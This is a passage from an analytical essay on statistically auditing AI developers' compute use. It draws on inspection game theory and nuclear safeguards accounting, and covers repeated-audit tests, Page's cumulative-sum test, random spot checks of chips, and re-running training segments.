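A compute auditor that decides each month whether to audit is in a similar position. If the developer is always honest, audits produce nothing except false alarms, so the auditor is tempted to stop. Once it stops, cheating pays. Avenhaus shows that when detection is good enough to deter a developer who expects an audit, the stable outcome is that both sides act unpredictably. The developer cheats with probability

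1 ÷ [1 + (L/F) × (d/a)].

If an audit has 95% detection and 5% false alarms, and a miss is as bad for the auditor as 100 false alarms, the developer cheats about once in 1,900 months. If a miss is only as bad as ten false alarms, the developer cheats about once in 190 months. The cost-minimising method took the probability of cheating as an input, but here that probability follows from the audit's error rates and how much worse a miss is for the auditor than a false alarm.

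Avenhaus then changes the rules so that the auditor always audits and commits in advance to a false alarm probability that it announces to the developer. The developer stays honest if the announced figure is high enough for the detection probability to meet the deterrence condition. The auditor's best choice is the lowest such figure, because anything higher only adds false alarms. With the weak penalty and 3.29σ hidden, that is about 0.7%. The commitment eliminates the rare cheating that occurred without it.

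At exactly this point, the developer neither gains nor loses by cheating. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) explains why we should still expect honesty. If the developer cheated when indifferent, the inspector could tighten the rule slightly and make honesty strictly better for the developer.

Von Stengel's own model has an inspector with fewer inspections than time periods. The inspector commits to the same random schedule it would have used anyway, for example by letting a roulette wheel decide each day. The other side would sometimes violate without this commitment, but with it behaves legally as long as any inspections remain, and is no worse off. The model assumes that an inspection always catches a violation in progress and never raises a false alarm. It also lets the violator count inspections, so violations begin after the last one. A compute auditor should therefore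 publish the probability of an inspection but keep some inspections in reserve, so the developer never knows that none remain.

The inspector and the operator can both gain when the inspector announces its strategy, because their interests partly overlap. *Inspector Leadership* (2009) points out that an inspector and an honest operator both want to avoid false alarms. The survey *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) treats announcing a strategy and committing to it as a natural fit for inspections.

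The announcement works only if the developer believes it, so the agency must not be able to quietly widen its tolerance after a few embarrassing false alarms. Publishing the tolerance also helps a developer cheat if the penalty is too weak. In the earlier example, a developer who knew the threshold was 1.645σ could work out that 1.15σ was the best amount to hide. The agency should therefore announce a rule that already deters every amount that matters. *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games* (Avenhaus and Okada, 1992) shows how to find such a rule when the developer can spread a fixed total over several audits. For each false alarm probability, the inspector finds the test that performs best against the hardest-to-detect way of spreading the total. The inspector then chooses the false alarm probability at which cheating no longer benefits the developer. The result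 assumes that both sides care only about whether detection happens, not when.

### Where deterrence falls short

Some gains from cheating are larger than any penalty other states could impose. If a hidden model would give a state a lasting military advantage worth 99 times the largest possible penalty, deterrence requires a 99% detection probability. A much lower probability can deter a rational government, 32% in Gan's example, but a government that cheats anyway would then succeed 68% of the time. Someone who thinks the outcome would be catastrophic may want that figure below 10%. This would take six times as much monitoring as 32% detection and cost more than three times what either country gains from the pause, so neither would agree to it. On Gan's figures, the most monitoring both would accept gives a detection probability of about 49% at the start of the pause.

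Detection also has to come early enough for someone to respond. *Timely inspection and deterrence* calls the longest acceptable delay the critical time. In Gan's model, it is 12 months at the start of the pause but less than six months after two years, because both countries keep adding chips and a secret program can catch up faster. The monitoring needed to deter cheating doubles over those two years. A fixed annual detection probability could therefore become inadequate well before the agreement ends.

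Penalties are often uncertain as well. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), an overview of ways to verify and enforce AI agreements, stops at detection and leaves open what response would deter violations. If other governments act on only a share s of detected violations, and the developer keeps its gain in the remaining cases, the condition becomes

d × s ≥ G ÷ (G + P).

If only 70% of detections lead to a response, even a perfect audit would not deter cheating under the weak penalty, because 70% is less than the required 80%. Under the heavy penalty, the auditor would only have to raise detection from 10% to 14%. But a very heavy penalty may be less credible. In Gan's model, the threat to resume development is credible only if resuming is better for the wronged country than continuing to wait. A fine that would bankrupt an important company, or a sanction that would hurt the states imposing it,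 may lack credibility for the same reason.

Deterrence does little to prevent unintended violations. A research team might exceed its limit without telling management, or a company might misunderstand what it has to declare. A dangerous model trained by mistake could do as much harm as one trained on purpose. Avenhaus reports that including passengers who left their monthly ticket at home barely changes his results for ticket checks, but a forgotten ticket does no harm. With the heavy penalty, the tolerance of 4.57σ would deter a calculating developer but still miss 90% of accidental violations of 3.29σ.

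The cost-minimising threshold is easier to defend for accidents than for deliberate cheating, because a careless team does not watch the audit's record and wait for the tolerance to rise. An auditor could estimate q from how often cooperative developers discover their own mistakes, and the resulting threshold would not depend on the penalty for deliberate cheating.

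## What repeated audits add

Most of the calculations so far treated each audit on its own. A developer under monthly audits has to pass all of them, and the auditor can add the gaps together and test the total. Both checks lower the amount of compute a developer can hide each month, but a patient developer can spread the hidden compute over more months.

### Adding up the gaps

Call the random error of one audit r and the systematic error s, both as standard deviations. An honest developer's gap in any month is the systematic error, which stays the same, plus a new random error. A sum of n gaps contains the same systematic error n times, so that part has a standard deviation of n × s and a variance of n² × s². The random errors are independent, so their variances simply add up to n × r². Together,

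variance of n summed gaps = n × r² + n² × s².

Taking the square root and dividing by n gives the error per month, √(r²/n + s²). The r²/n term shrinks as audits accumulate, but the s² term stays the same.

In the running example, one audit can reliably detect hidden compute equal to 16.5% of the month's total (3.29 × 5%). If the whole 5% error were random, twelve audits combined could reliably detect 4.7% hidden every month. With the assumed split of 4% random and 3% systematic error, the threshold after twelve audits is 10.6%, and no number of audits could lower it below 9.9% (3.29 × 3%).

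| Audits added | Detectable per month, all error random | Detectable per month, 4%/3% split | Total over the period, 4%/3% split (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.5% | 16.5% | 8.2 × 10²⁴ |
| 3 | 9.5% | 12.5% | 1.9 × 10²⁵ |
| 6 | 6.7% | 11.2% | 3.4 × 10²⁵ |
| 12 | 4.7% | 10.6% | 6.3 × 10²⁵ |
| 24 | 3.4% | 10.2% | 1.2 × 10²⁶ |

The last column matters most for a rule about training runs. The amount a developer can hide each month falls, but the total it can accumulate grows from 8.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP after one month to about 6.3 × 10²⁵ after twelve, close to Epoch AI's estimate for all of GPT-5's training. Without systematic error, the total still grows, but only to 2.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP after a year.

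A developer that needs a fixed amount of hidden compute is therefore less likely to be caught if it spreads the use over a longer period. The chance of detecting 10²⁵ hidden FLOP is 99% if the developer uses it all in a single month, but 13% if it spreads the same amount evenly over a year and the auditor tests the yearly total. An agency that calls its audits adequate for detecting 10²⁵ FLOP has to specify the period over which that amount is used.

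Repeating audits may not reduce ambiguity that the developer controls at all. The strictest power-meter bound still leaves 7.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP a month ambiguous. If other errors are 1% and entirely random, summing twelve audits lowers the smallest detectable amount only from about 9 × 10²⁴ to 7.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP a month. Over the year, the ambiguity alone adds up to 8.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

### Recalibrating, and knowing the systematic error

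The auditor can lower the floor by replacing the systematic error from time to time. Shoman (2024), in *MAPIT User's Guide*, the manual for a Sandia program that simulates nuclear accounting, treats a systematic error as a bias that holds for one calibration period and then takes a new, independent value. If each calibration lasts c months, the variance of n summed gaps becomes

n × r² + n × c × s².

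With a fresh calibration every three months, the running example's twelve audits would detect 6.2% a month instead of 10.6%.

This works only if the new calibration is independent of the old one. Replacing the power meters would make the meters' error independent of the earlier error, but it wouldn't change the error from an assumption, such as 40% utilisation, that the auditor reuses each quarter. To make that error independent too, the auditor would need a new benchmark, preferably from different engineers on different test machines.

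Summing also makes it more important to know the size of the systematic error. A true systematic error of 4.5% instead of 3% raised the false alarm probability for one audit from 5% to about 9%. For the yearly total, the probability reaches 13%, because systematic error makes up a larger share of the error in the total.

Nuclear statisticians widen their thresholds to allow for such mistakes. In *An Overview of Statistical Methods used in Nuclear Safeguards*, Burr, Bonner and colleagues consider an inspector who estimates the errors from ten paired measurements in each of three earlier inspections, with random and systematic errors of equal size. If the inspector sets the threshold at 1.65 times the estimated σ, there is only a 38% chance that the real false alarm probability is 5% or less. To be 99% sure of staying within 5%, the inspector has to use 2.94 times the estimated σ, or 4.23 times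 if the systematic error is four times the random one. Those wider thresholds also let through larger violations. An audit agency would have to accept this in its first years, since it would have few past audits to learn from.

### How false alarms accumulate

An honest developer faces a 5% chance of a false alarm in each monthly audit. If the audits are independent, the chance of passing all twelve in a year is 0.95¹², or 54%, so the chance of at least one false alarm is 46%. Over two years it is 71%.

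Nuclear practice avoids this by fixing the probability for the whole period. Burr and colleagues set thresholds so that the false alarm probability for the analysis period, usually a year, is 5%. To get the same result from n independent audits, each one needs a false alarm probability of

a = 1 − 0.95^(1/n).

With twelve audits a year, the false alarm rate allowed per audit is 0.43%, which raises the monthly alarm threshold from 1.645σ to 2.63σ, or 6.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The smallest amount that the auditor can reliably detect in one month then rises from 8.2 × 10²⁴ to 1.07 × 10²⁵ FLOP. This is just above the EU threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, so an audit that was adequate when the agency allowed a 5% chance of a false alarm each month is not quite adequate when it allows 5% a year. It would detect 10²⁵ hidden FLOP 91% of the time.

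Systematic error concentrates false alarms on fewer developers. With the 4%/3% split, unadjusted monthly tests flag about 32% of honest developers at least once a year rather than 46%, but the average number of alarms stays the same. An honest developer that triggers an alarm in January has about a 17% chance of triggering another in February, compared with 5% if the errors were independent, so two alarms in a row are not independent evidence of a violation.

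### Steady and one-off violations

An auditor with twelve monthly gaps can test each one or test only their sum. The better choice depends on how the developer hides compute. For a fair comparison, suppose both methods have a 5% false alarm probability per year and all the error is random.

Suppose first that a developer hides 0.95σ (2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP) every month. The gap has less than a 5% chance of exceeding 2.63σ in any one month, so an auditor who checks each month separately catches the developer 43% of the time over twelve months. If the auditor instead tests the sum of the twelve gaps, the hidden amount is 12 × 0.95σ, while the standard deviation is only √12 × σ. The total therefore averages 3.29 standard deviations above zero, and the auditor catches the developer 95% of the time.

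Suppose the developer hides 3.29σ in March and nothing in any other month. The March test detects this about 75% of the time. A test on the yearly sum detects it 24% of the time, because the sum also includes the noise from the other eleven months.

The table also shows the same violations under the 4%/3% split, again with a false alarm rate of 5% a year. The monthly threshold is slightly lower, about 2.56σ, because the errors are now correlated.

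| Test | Steady 0.95σ, random error only | Single 3.29σ, random error only | Steady 0.95σ, 4%/3% split | Single 3.29σ, 4%/3% split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twelve monthly tests | 43% | 75% | 34% | 77% |
| One yearly sum | 95% | 24% | 43% | 11% |

Systematic error removes most of the yearly sum's advantage. The sum still detects steady hiding more often than monthly tests do (43% versus 34%), but it is far worse at detecting a one-off violation. An auditor who doubts that the errors are mostly random has little reason to give up monthly tests.

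The auditor can also run both and divide the allowed false alarms between them. If the only error is random and each method is allowed a 2.5% false alarm rate per year, the yearly sum still catches the steady violation 91% of the time, and the monthly tests catch the single violation 67% of the time. The lower detection rates seem acceptable because the auditor doesn't have to guess the developer's plan.

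A yearly test is also less likely to catch a violation that spans two calendar years. Burr and colleagues point out that an operator can lower the detection probability by taking half of a significant quantity in one year and half in the next, although the diversion then takes longer than a year. In a compute audit, a developer that hides 0.95σ a month from July to the following June splits the hidden compute evenly between two yearly totals. Each total then has a 50% chance of raising an alarm, so the chance of at least one alarm is 75% instead of 95%.

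### The nuclear result on dividing accounts

Around 1980, Avenhaus and Jaech studied the same choice for nuclear plants in *On Subdividing Material Balances in Time and/or Space*. According to Shoman's summary, they found that when a loss is spread over several periods in an unknown pattern and the false alarm probability is fixed, the test most likely to detect it uses only the overall balance and ignores the ones in between. Accounts for shorter periods or smaller areas each have a smaller error, but closing the accounts monthly does not improve on a single three-month account if the goal is to detect a loss within three months. Weighted averages of the monthly results do worse than the single account, and so does testing each month and combining the test results.

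Avenhaus and Jaech considered only random errors. Shoman reports that Burr and Hamada later showed that including systematic error does not make subdivision any more effective. The conclusion does not apply when the loss is abrupt or when the inspector knows its pattern in advance.

The result describes the worst case, which fits a developer that studies the audit before deciding how to cheat. In the pattern that is hardest to detect, the amount hidden in each period is proportional to that period's error variance plus its covariances with all the other periods (a covariance measures how far two errors move together). In the running example this sum is the same for every month, so a developer that wants to hide a fixed yearly amount does best to divide it equally. If one month had twice as much computation as the others, with the same percentage errors, the developer would do best to hide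 about 2.2 times as much in that month as in each of the others.

In nuclear accounting, the plutonium in a plant at the end of April is also the opening stock for May. A mistake in measuring it makes one month's balance too high and the next too low, and the two errors cancel when the inspector adds the balances. Compute audits have no opening stock because chip-hours can't be stored. The closest equivalent is a training run that continues past midnight on 30 April, which the developer may assign to the wrong month. Adding the two months together removes that error, but not an error in assumed utilisation.

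Compute auditors can read their meters without stopping the chips, so they can keep the monthly results with little extra effort, even if the formal test uses only their sum. The monthly results show roughly when a gap appeared, so auditors know which job logs to examine. Shoman describes this ability to localise a loss as the main benefit of smaller accounts.

### Page's cumulative-sum test

A yearly sum comes too late if the rule is meant to stop a model before its training finishes. Avenhaus (1984), in *Decision Procedures for Material Balance Sequences*, states the goals of nuclear inspection as two statistical aims: a high probability of detection and a short expected time to detection. Burr and Hamada's *Revisiting Statistical Aspects of Nuclear Material Accounting* (2013) sorts testing methods by these aims. In period-driven testing, inspectors decide at fixed dates, such as the end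 of the year, while in data-driven testing they decide after each new result whether to raise an alarm or continue.

The most popular data-driven method in nuclear accounting is Page's test. The auditor keeps a running score, starting at zero. Each month the auditor divides the new gap by σ to get y, adds y to the score and subtracts a fixed allowance k. If the result is negative, the score goes back to zero:

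new score = max(old score + y − k, 0).

The score triggers an alarm when it exceeds a limit h. Shoman's rule of thumb is to set k at half the monthly violation the auditor wants to detect, measured in σ.

Suppose a cheating developer hides δ × σ a month. At a gap of y, the ratio of the cheating bell curve's height to the honest one's has the logarithm δ × (y − δ/2). A gap larger than δ/2 therefore favours cheating, a smaller one favours honesty, and a gap of exactly δ/2 favours neither, which is why k is half of δ. Adding y − k each month adds up this evidence. Resetting the total to zero whenever it turns negative prevents a long honest record from offsetting evidence of later hidden training.

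In an invented series, the developer is honest for four months and then hides 1σ, or 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, every month. The auditor uses k = 0.5 and h = 4.

| Month | Gap in σ (y) | Old score + y − 0.5 | New score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | −0.1 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.9 | −1.4 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 5 (hiding begins) | 1.5 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 6 | 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 7 | 1.6 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
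| 8 | 1.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 4.6 | 4.6 (alarm) |

No single gap exceeds even the loose monthly threshold of 1.645σ, but the score crosses its limit in month 10, after the developer has hidden 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations over six months. By then the ten gaps sum to 8.1σ, above the yearly threshold of 5.7σ, so an auditor who waited until the end of the year would probably have caught the developer too, but two months later.

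A higher limit h reduces false alarms but takes longer to detect violations. These averages come from a standard approximation for k = 0.5 and independent, normally distributed errors.

| Limit h | Average time between false alarms | Average delay in detecting 1σ a month |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 years | 6.4 months |
| 4 | 28 years | 8.4 months |
| 5 | 78 years | 10.4 months |

Raising the limit h by 1 adds two months of delay and makes false alarms almost three times as rare. A limit of about 3.7 gives one false alarm every 20 years, roughly the rate of a yearly test at 5%, and a delay of a little under eight months. During that delay, the developer hides nearly 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, six times the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3.

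The right k depends on the type of violation. With k = 1.65 and a limit h of about 1, a single gap of roughly 2.7σ raises an alarm, so the test behaves much like a monthly test with a threshold of 2.63σ. Burr and colleagues suggest running two of Page's tests side by side, one with a large k and small h for abrupt losses and one with a small k and large h for slow ones. The auditor then has to set both limits so that the combined false alarm probability stays within the allowed level.

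### Removing a steady error from the sequence

Page's test assumes that honest gaps average zero, which isn't true when there is a systematic error. Suppose the auditor's assumptions make an honest developer's measured total 3% too high every month, with a random error of 4% on top. The honest gap then averages 0.6σ, which is more than the allowance of 0.5σ, so the score drifts upwards. The first false alarm would come after about two years on average with h = 4, instead of 28 years.

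Nuclear statisticians deal with this by testing only the part of each new gap that earlier gaps did not predict. Under the simple error model used here, the prediction after n audits is

predicted gap = [n × s² ÷ (n × s² + r²)] × average of the earlier gaps.

After twelve audits with the 4%/3% split, the fraction in square brackets is 0.87, so the auditor expects the next gap to be 87% of the average so far and tests the difference between the actual gap and that expected value. The standard deviation of this difference is 4.1% instead of 5%, because the earlier audits have revealed most of the systematic error. Burr and colleagues recommend this transformation partly because the errors become smaller later in the sequence and the auditor can reuse the same thresholds at sites with different patterns of error. They add that it does not raise the detection probability for every kind of loss.

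The gain is large if the developer was honest at first. After twelve honest months, the auditor could reliably detect steady hiding of 5.2% a month over the following year, about half the 10.6% detectable with the plain sum. This is well below the systematic floor of 9.9% because the auditor now looks for a change in the gap, which cancels any constant error.

If the developer was hiding compute from the first month, the transformation also removes most of it, as bad calibration records would. By month 13, the transformation would have removed 87% of a steady hidden amount from the remainder.

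### Near-real-time accounting

Engineers developed these methods for near-real-time accounting, in which a plant estimates its plutonium every week or two without stopping. In *Investigations on Detection Sensitivity of the NRTA Method*, Gupta, Bicking and Koutsouvelis (1985) simulated a plant that reprocesses 1,000 tonnes of fuel a year, with a balance every ten working days, or 20 a year. In the simulation, no one removed plutonium during the first 20 periods. Someone then removed it either all in one period or in equal parts over the next 20. The inspector applied a two-sided version of Page's test to the unpredicted part of each balance, with a false alarm probability of 5%.

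The inspector could detect a loss of about 17 kg with 95% probability if the material disappeared at once, and about 28 kg if it disappeared gradually. With one conventional balance a year, the detectable loss was over 350 kg. Detection was also faster, and the inspector would have a more than 99% chance of noticing an abrupt loss of 25 kg within three weeks. Halving the 1% error in measuring the plant's input lowered the detectable loss to about 11 kg if abrupt and 18 kg if gradual.

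These figures seem to contradict Avenhaus and Jaech, who found that intermediate balances do not help detect slow losses. The honest first year probably explains most of the difference. That year lets the inspector estimate the persistent errors and subtract them, whereas Avenhaus and Jaech allowed the loss to follow any pattern across the whole period. Gupta and colleagues say their method needs several diversion-free periods first.

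They consider this condition easy to meet. The IAEA had never reported a diversion, and they propose treating any year that ends with a clean report as honest. That reasoning is weak if the clean report rests on accounting alone. An annual balance that reliably detects only losses of 350 kg or more cannot show that nobody took 28 kg, so a diversion already under way could become part of the baseline. A compute agency could make the same mistake. In the running example, twelve passed audits are good evidence against steady hiding of more than 10.6% of a month's compute, but not against steady hiding of 5%.

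Even the improved figures are two to three and a half times the significant quantity of 8 kg. They come from a simulation, and Gupta and colleagues expect somewhat worse results at real plants. The researchers also found that the test may lose sensitivity if an operator removes plutonium in one period and returns part of it later. A developer can't return operations, but it could imitate this by declaring more operations than it performed in some months, which would make the gap negative and push the score back towards zero.

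Frequent accounts do help detect sudden losses, as Miller showed for weekly accounts. Hakkila, Gutmacher and colleagues (1981), in *Integrated International Safeguards Concepts for Fuel Reprocessing*, calculated the chance of detecting an 8 kg loss in a single balance at a plant in Barnwell, South Carolina. In the area where the plant separates plutonium from the rest of the fuel, the chance was 97% if the balance covered 7 days, 82% for 30 days, 25% for 180 days and 20% for 360 days.

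Those percentages allow a 5% false alarm probability in every balance. If a plant closed its accounts every week and successive errors were independent, it would have a 93% chance of at least one false alarm a year. Lowering that chance to 5% would require a threshold of about 3.1σ, and by the detection formula the chance of catching 8 kg in one week would fall from 97% to about 67%. Hakkila and colleagues concluded that their methods could meet the IAEA's guidelines for abrupt losses in the separation area, but that slow losses remained a problem because of the plant's high throughput and errors that nobody could reduce further.

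Burr and colleagues reach a similar judgement almost four decades later. They call frequent accounting valuable but "not a panacea", because a single yearly test is better at detecting a slow loss, while frequent tests are much better at detecting a loss within a day. The case for frequent testing is somewhat stronger for compute than for plutonium, because the extra accounts are nearly free.

### Compute split across sites

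A developer can split hidden compute across sites as well as months, and the same formula applies. If m equal sites each have an independent error r and share a systematic error s, the variance of their summed gaps is m × r² + m² × s².

In the earlier case, a developer hides 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP at each of ten sites in one month. If the auditor tests the sites separately and allows a 5% chance of at least one false alarm across the ten, the detection probability is about 59%, assuming independent errors. Testing the sum of the ten gaps raises it to 98%.

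That improvement depends on the errors being independent across sites. If the auditor uses the same utilisation estimate everywhere, all ten sites share the 3% systematic part of the error, and the pooled test catches the developer only 58% of the time. An agency that plans to pool results therefore has a reason to use different benchmarks at different sites. This would make individual audits harder to compare, but more of the errors would cancel.

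Pooling sites is also less likely to detect compute hidden at one site than testing each site separately. If errors are independent, 8.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP hidden in a single data centre has a 27% chance of raising an alarm in a pooled test and a 76% chance in separate tests. Avenhaus and Jaech's result applies to space as well as time, so dividing a plant into smaller areas does not help detect a loss spread over all of them, but it can help detect a concentrated one. The auditor can run both pooled and separate tests and divide the false alarm probability between them, as with monthly and yearly tests.

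A pooled total also has the advantage of ignoring mistakes about where a job ran. If a developer declares a run at one site but moves half of it to another, the first site has a negative gap and the second a positive gap of the same size. Separate tests might flag the second site, but the sum is unaffected. This cancellation can be misleading when the sites belong to unrelated companies, because an overestimate at one can cancel out a violation at the other. Pooling across companies makes sense only where the auditor suspects that they are contributing to one secret run, as in Shavit's example.

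### Compute split across cloud accounts

When a developer rents chips from cloud companies, repeated audits have little random error to average away, because the companies bill by the chip-hour and so know each account's usage almost exactly. The difficulty is knowing which accounts belong to the same developer. If a developer spreads its usage over ten accounts, each using a tenth of a reporting threshold, they look like ten small customers unless someone links them.

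In *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance Is Likely Feasible*, Seferis and Fist (2026) examine this kind of evasion, in which developers split or modify their workloads to avoid regulation. They propose a detection method based on what cloud companies can realistically observe, test it against a range of possible adversaries, and conclude that detection is probably feasible and practical. They warn that future changes in AI workloads could invalidate the method, and discuss how to adapt it.

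False alarms accumulate here too, and faster than in monthly audits. A cloud company with 1,000 accounts has 499,500 possible pairs. If it compares every pair and wrongly connects one unrelated pair in 1,000, it will produce about 500 false connections. There are even more possible groups of three or more accounts. The company would need to narrow the search first, for example to accounts that share a payment method or exchange large amounts of data, and add up the compute only within those groups. A developer that knows which links the company looks for can try to avoid them, but accounts that jointly train one model at the same time still have to exchange data.

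## Random spot checks of chips and workloads

Combining audits does little to reduce persistent errors, such as a wrong utilisation estimate. Spot checks avoid many of these errors because they don't rely on totals. The auditor picks one chip at one moment, or one job, and checks whether it matches the declaration. Unlike a comparison of totals, which covers the whole site, a spot check gives detailed evidence about only one small piece of work, so the result depends on how many checks the auditor makes and how they choose them.

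### How many checks an auditor needs

Suppose a share f of a site's chip-time went to undeclared work, and a check always recognises such work when it lands on it. One random check then misses with probability 1 − f. If the auditor chooses n checks independently, they all miss with probability (1 − f)ⁿ, so

detection probability = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

If 5% of chip-time is undeclared, 59 checks find some of it with a probability of 1 − 0.95⁵⁹, or 95%. The number of checks needed for a detection probability d is

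n = ln(1 − d) ÷ ln(1 − f),

which is roughly 3 ÷ f for 95% detection.

In the running example, 5% of the month's compute is 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 1σ. If a developer hid that amount, comparing totals would catch it only 26% of the time, while 59 perfect checks of chip-hours chosen at random from the month's 34.56 million would catch it 95% of the time. The table shows how many perfect checks are needed for a 95% chance of detecting each of the amounts discussed earlier, assuming hidden work runs as efficiently as declared work.

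| Hidden in one month (FLOP) | Share of a 48,000-chip site | Checks | Share of a 480,000-chip site | Checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ | 20% | 14 | 2% | 149 |
| 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 6.6% | 44 | 0.66% | 453 |
| 10²⁴ | 2% | 149 | 0.2% | 1,497 |
| 10²³ | 0.2% | 1,497 | 0.02% | 14,978 |

To catch 10²⁵ hidden FLOP at the larger site by comparing totals, the auditor would need the σ of about 0.6% calculated earlier, whereas the main obstacle to making 149 checks instead of 14 is cost.

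The auditor has to choose the checks independently across the whole site and month. A hidden run would probably occupy whole rows of neighbouring chips, so 59 checks in one row could all miss it. Spot checks are also a poor way to measure the size of a violation. Finding one undeclared job proves that hidden work took place but gives little indication of how much, and 59 clean checks show only, with 95% confidence, that less than 5% of chip-time was undeclared.

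### Work that is not on the list

An auditor who samples only declared jobs cannot find a job that the developer left off the list. If a developer accurately declares 200 jobs and secretly runs another, the auditor can re-run all 200 without finding anything wrong. The share of false entries on the list is zero, so the formula gives a detection probability of zero for any number of checks.

Baker and colleagues distinguish confirming that declared uses are accurate from confirming that the developer has accounted for all use of its known data centres. Re-running declared jobs serves the first goal and can expose a padded recipe. For the second, the auditor has to sample from a record the developer didn't write, such as a register of every chip and every hour. A device also has to record what each chip is doing at moments the developer can't predict.

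### Shavit's sampling formula

Shavit's 2023 scheme was one of the first detailed proposals for verifying limits on AI training. It would save copies of a model's parameters at random moments, because a developer who could predict the moments could swap in a fake model just before each copy. Firmware (low-level control software) on each chip would save the part of the model in that chip's memory and compute a hash, a short fingerprint of the copy that other data would almost certainly not match.

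Inspectors would then examine a random sample of chips. They would confirm each chip's serial number, look for tampering and read the stored hashes. The developer would have to produce a training record that explains each hash, so an undeclared run would show up as a hash without a genuine record.

The number of chips to inspect in each monitoring window is

chips to inspect = [ln(1 − d) ÷ ln(1 − f)] × (length of window ÷ length of training run).

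The part in square brackets is the formula from above. Here f is the chance that a randomly chosen chip holds evidence of the run, which is the product of two terms:

share of chips used = size of run ÷ (operations per chip per day × days of training × chips owned)

chance that a chip saved a copy = 1 − e^(−copies per day × days in window).

For the share of chips used, Shavit assumes that every chip runs at its peak rate, so the developer needs as few chips as possible, which is the hardest case for the inspector. The other term is the chance that a chip saves at least one copy during the window. Because copies are saved at random times, an average of one every ten days gives a 95% chance over a 30-day window. The ratio of window to training time reduces the sample needed for longer runs, because inspectors get several chances to find them.

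A training run the size of GPT-3's uses 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP. An H100 can do about 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations a day, so the run takes about 3,640 chip-days, or 121 chips for 30 days. If the developer owns 100,000 chips, a randomly chosen chip has a 0.12% chance of being one of the 121 and a 0.115% chance of also holding a copy. To meet Shavit's target of 90% detection, inspectors need to check about 2,000 chips a month, or 24,300 a year.

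These rows come from Shavit's table, which uses the same assumptions.

| Training run | Size (FLOP) | H100-days at peak rate | Inspections a year, 100,000 chips | Inspections a year, 10 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3.14 × 10²³ | 3,640 | 24,300 | 2,430,000 |
| Chinchilla | 5.76 × 10²³ | 6,670 | 13,300 | 1,330,000 |
| PaLM | 2.56 × 10²⁴ | 29,600 | 2,980 | 299,000 |
| Chinchilla-280B (projected) | 9.9 × 10²⁴ | 115,000 | 771 | 77,200 |

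The table uses a close approximation to the formula, so its last row shows 771 where the formula would give 758. Each size listed is the legal limit, and the 90% guarantee applies only to runs at least twice that size, for the reason given earlier.

Spreading the work differently would hardly help the developer. If it used fewer chips over a longer period, each inspection would be less likely to sample one of them, but there would be more rounds of inspection, and Shavit calculates that the probability of detection would fall by less than 5%. If it used more chips for a shorter time, the same number of copies would be spread over more chips, which would make detection more likely.

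Shavit also estimated the size of a worldwide inspectorate. Catching runs of about 10²⁵ FLOP among 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, would take about 232,000 inspections a year. If an inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, that would require about 232 inspectors. The IAEA had 280 in 2021.

The table is now mainly of historical interest because its largest run is less than a sixth of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-5. The scheme also needs firmware that a hostile owner cannot alter, and Kimpson and colleagues wrote in November 2026 that such trusted monitoring firmware did not yet exist. Shavit acknowledged that hundreds of thousands of chips already sold might be impossible to retrofit. Baker and colleagues responded to such problems by making on-chip records one of six possible layers of verification, alongside network taps, analogue sensors, whistleblowers, staff interviews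 and national intelligence. Some taps and sensors could be added to existing chips, and the newest sampling proposals rely on taps.

### Checks that make mistakes

A real check can miss undeclared work. If it recognises that work only 80% of the time, the auditor has to replace f, the undeclared share of chip-time, with 0.8 × f. When 5% of chip-time is undeclared, 59 checks then have a 91% chance of detecting it instead of 95%, and the auditor needs 74 checks to get back to 95%.

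False mismatches are often a bigger problem. Suppose an auditor re-runs declared jobs, and the re-run of an honest job fails to match 0.1% of the time. With 149 re-runs, an honest developer has a 14% chance (1 − 0.999¹⁴⁹) of at least one mismatch. With 1,497 re-runs, the chance is 78%. The auditor needs more checks to find smaller violations, but each check raises the chance of a false alarm.

Each re-run would need a false mismatch rate of about 0.034% to keep the false alarm probability at 5% across all 149. The auditor could instead raise an alarm only after two mismatches. That cuts the false alarm probability from 14% to 1%, but it also lowers the chance of catching a developer who falsified 2% of the work from 95% to 80%. With 236 re-runs and the same two-mismatch rule, the chance of detection returns to 95% and the false alarm probability is 2.4%.

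### Re-running part of a training run

Re-running a whole training run would take as much compute as the original, so the auditor re-runs randomly chosen segments. Shavit's version builds on proof-of-learning. During training, the developer saves the complete model at regular intervals, along with the data and settings used between saves. The auditor loads one saved model, repeats the declared steps up to the next save, and measures the distance between the result and the model saved at that point. The segment passes if this distance is below a tolerance.

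The tolerance can't be zero, because tiny rounding differences between chips make even two honest runs diverge. As with totals, a tight tolerance fails honest segments, while a loose one makes it easier for the developer to construct a false record that passes.

No single tolerance suits every re-run, because the expected drift depends on the number of steps and the hardware. If each step added an independent error of the same size, a segment of 100 steps would drift about ten times as far as a single step, so a tolerance that suited the segment would be about ten times too loose for the single step. But training may amplify early differences, so the auditor would have to measure the drift in honest re-runs for each segment length and type of hardware. The calibration problems described earlier apply to these measurements too.

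Random sampling is a poor way to find a single false segment. If a developer splices two training runs together at one point in a record of 1,000 segments, the auditor would have to re-run 950 of them to have a 95% chance of finding the splice. To help narrow the search, the developer could be required to report the distance between successive saved models, so the auditor can check unusually large jumps first.

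A determined developer could also forge its training records. Shavit notes that researchers have already constructed false records that pass the original proof-of-learning test, and that a state might use more compute on a forgery than on the training itself. One defence is to make the developer submit a hash of its data and settings before training starts, when it can't yet know what the saved models will look like. This is harder in reinforcement learning, where the model generates much of the data during training. Another defence is to require every run to start from verifiably random parameters, which stops a developer from reporting one long run as several short ones. In 2025, Baker and colleagues still listed detecting such forgeries as an open problem.

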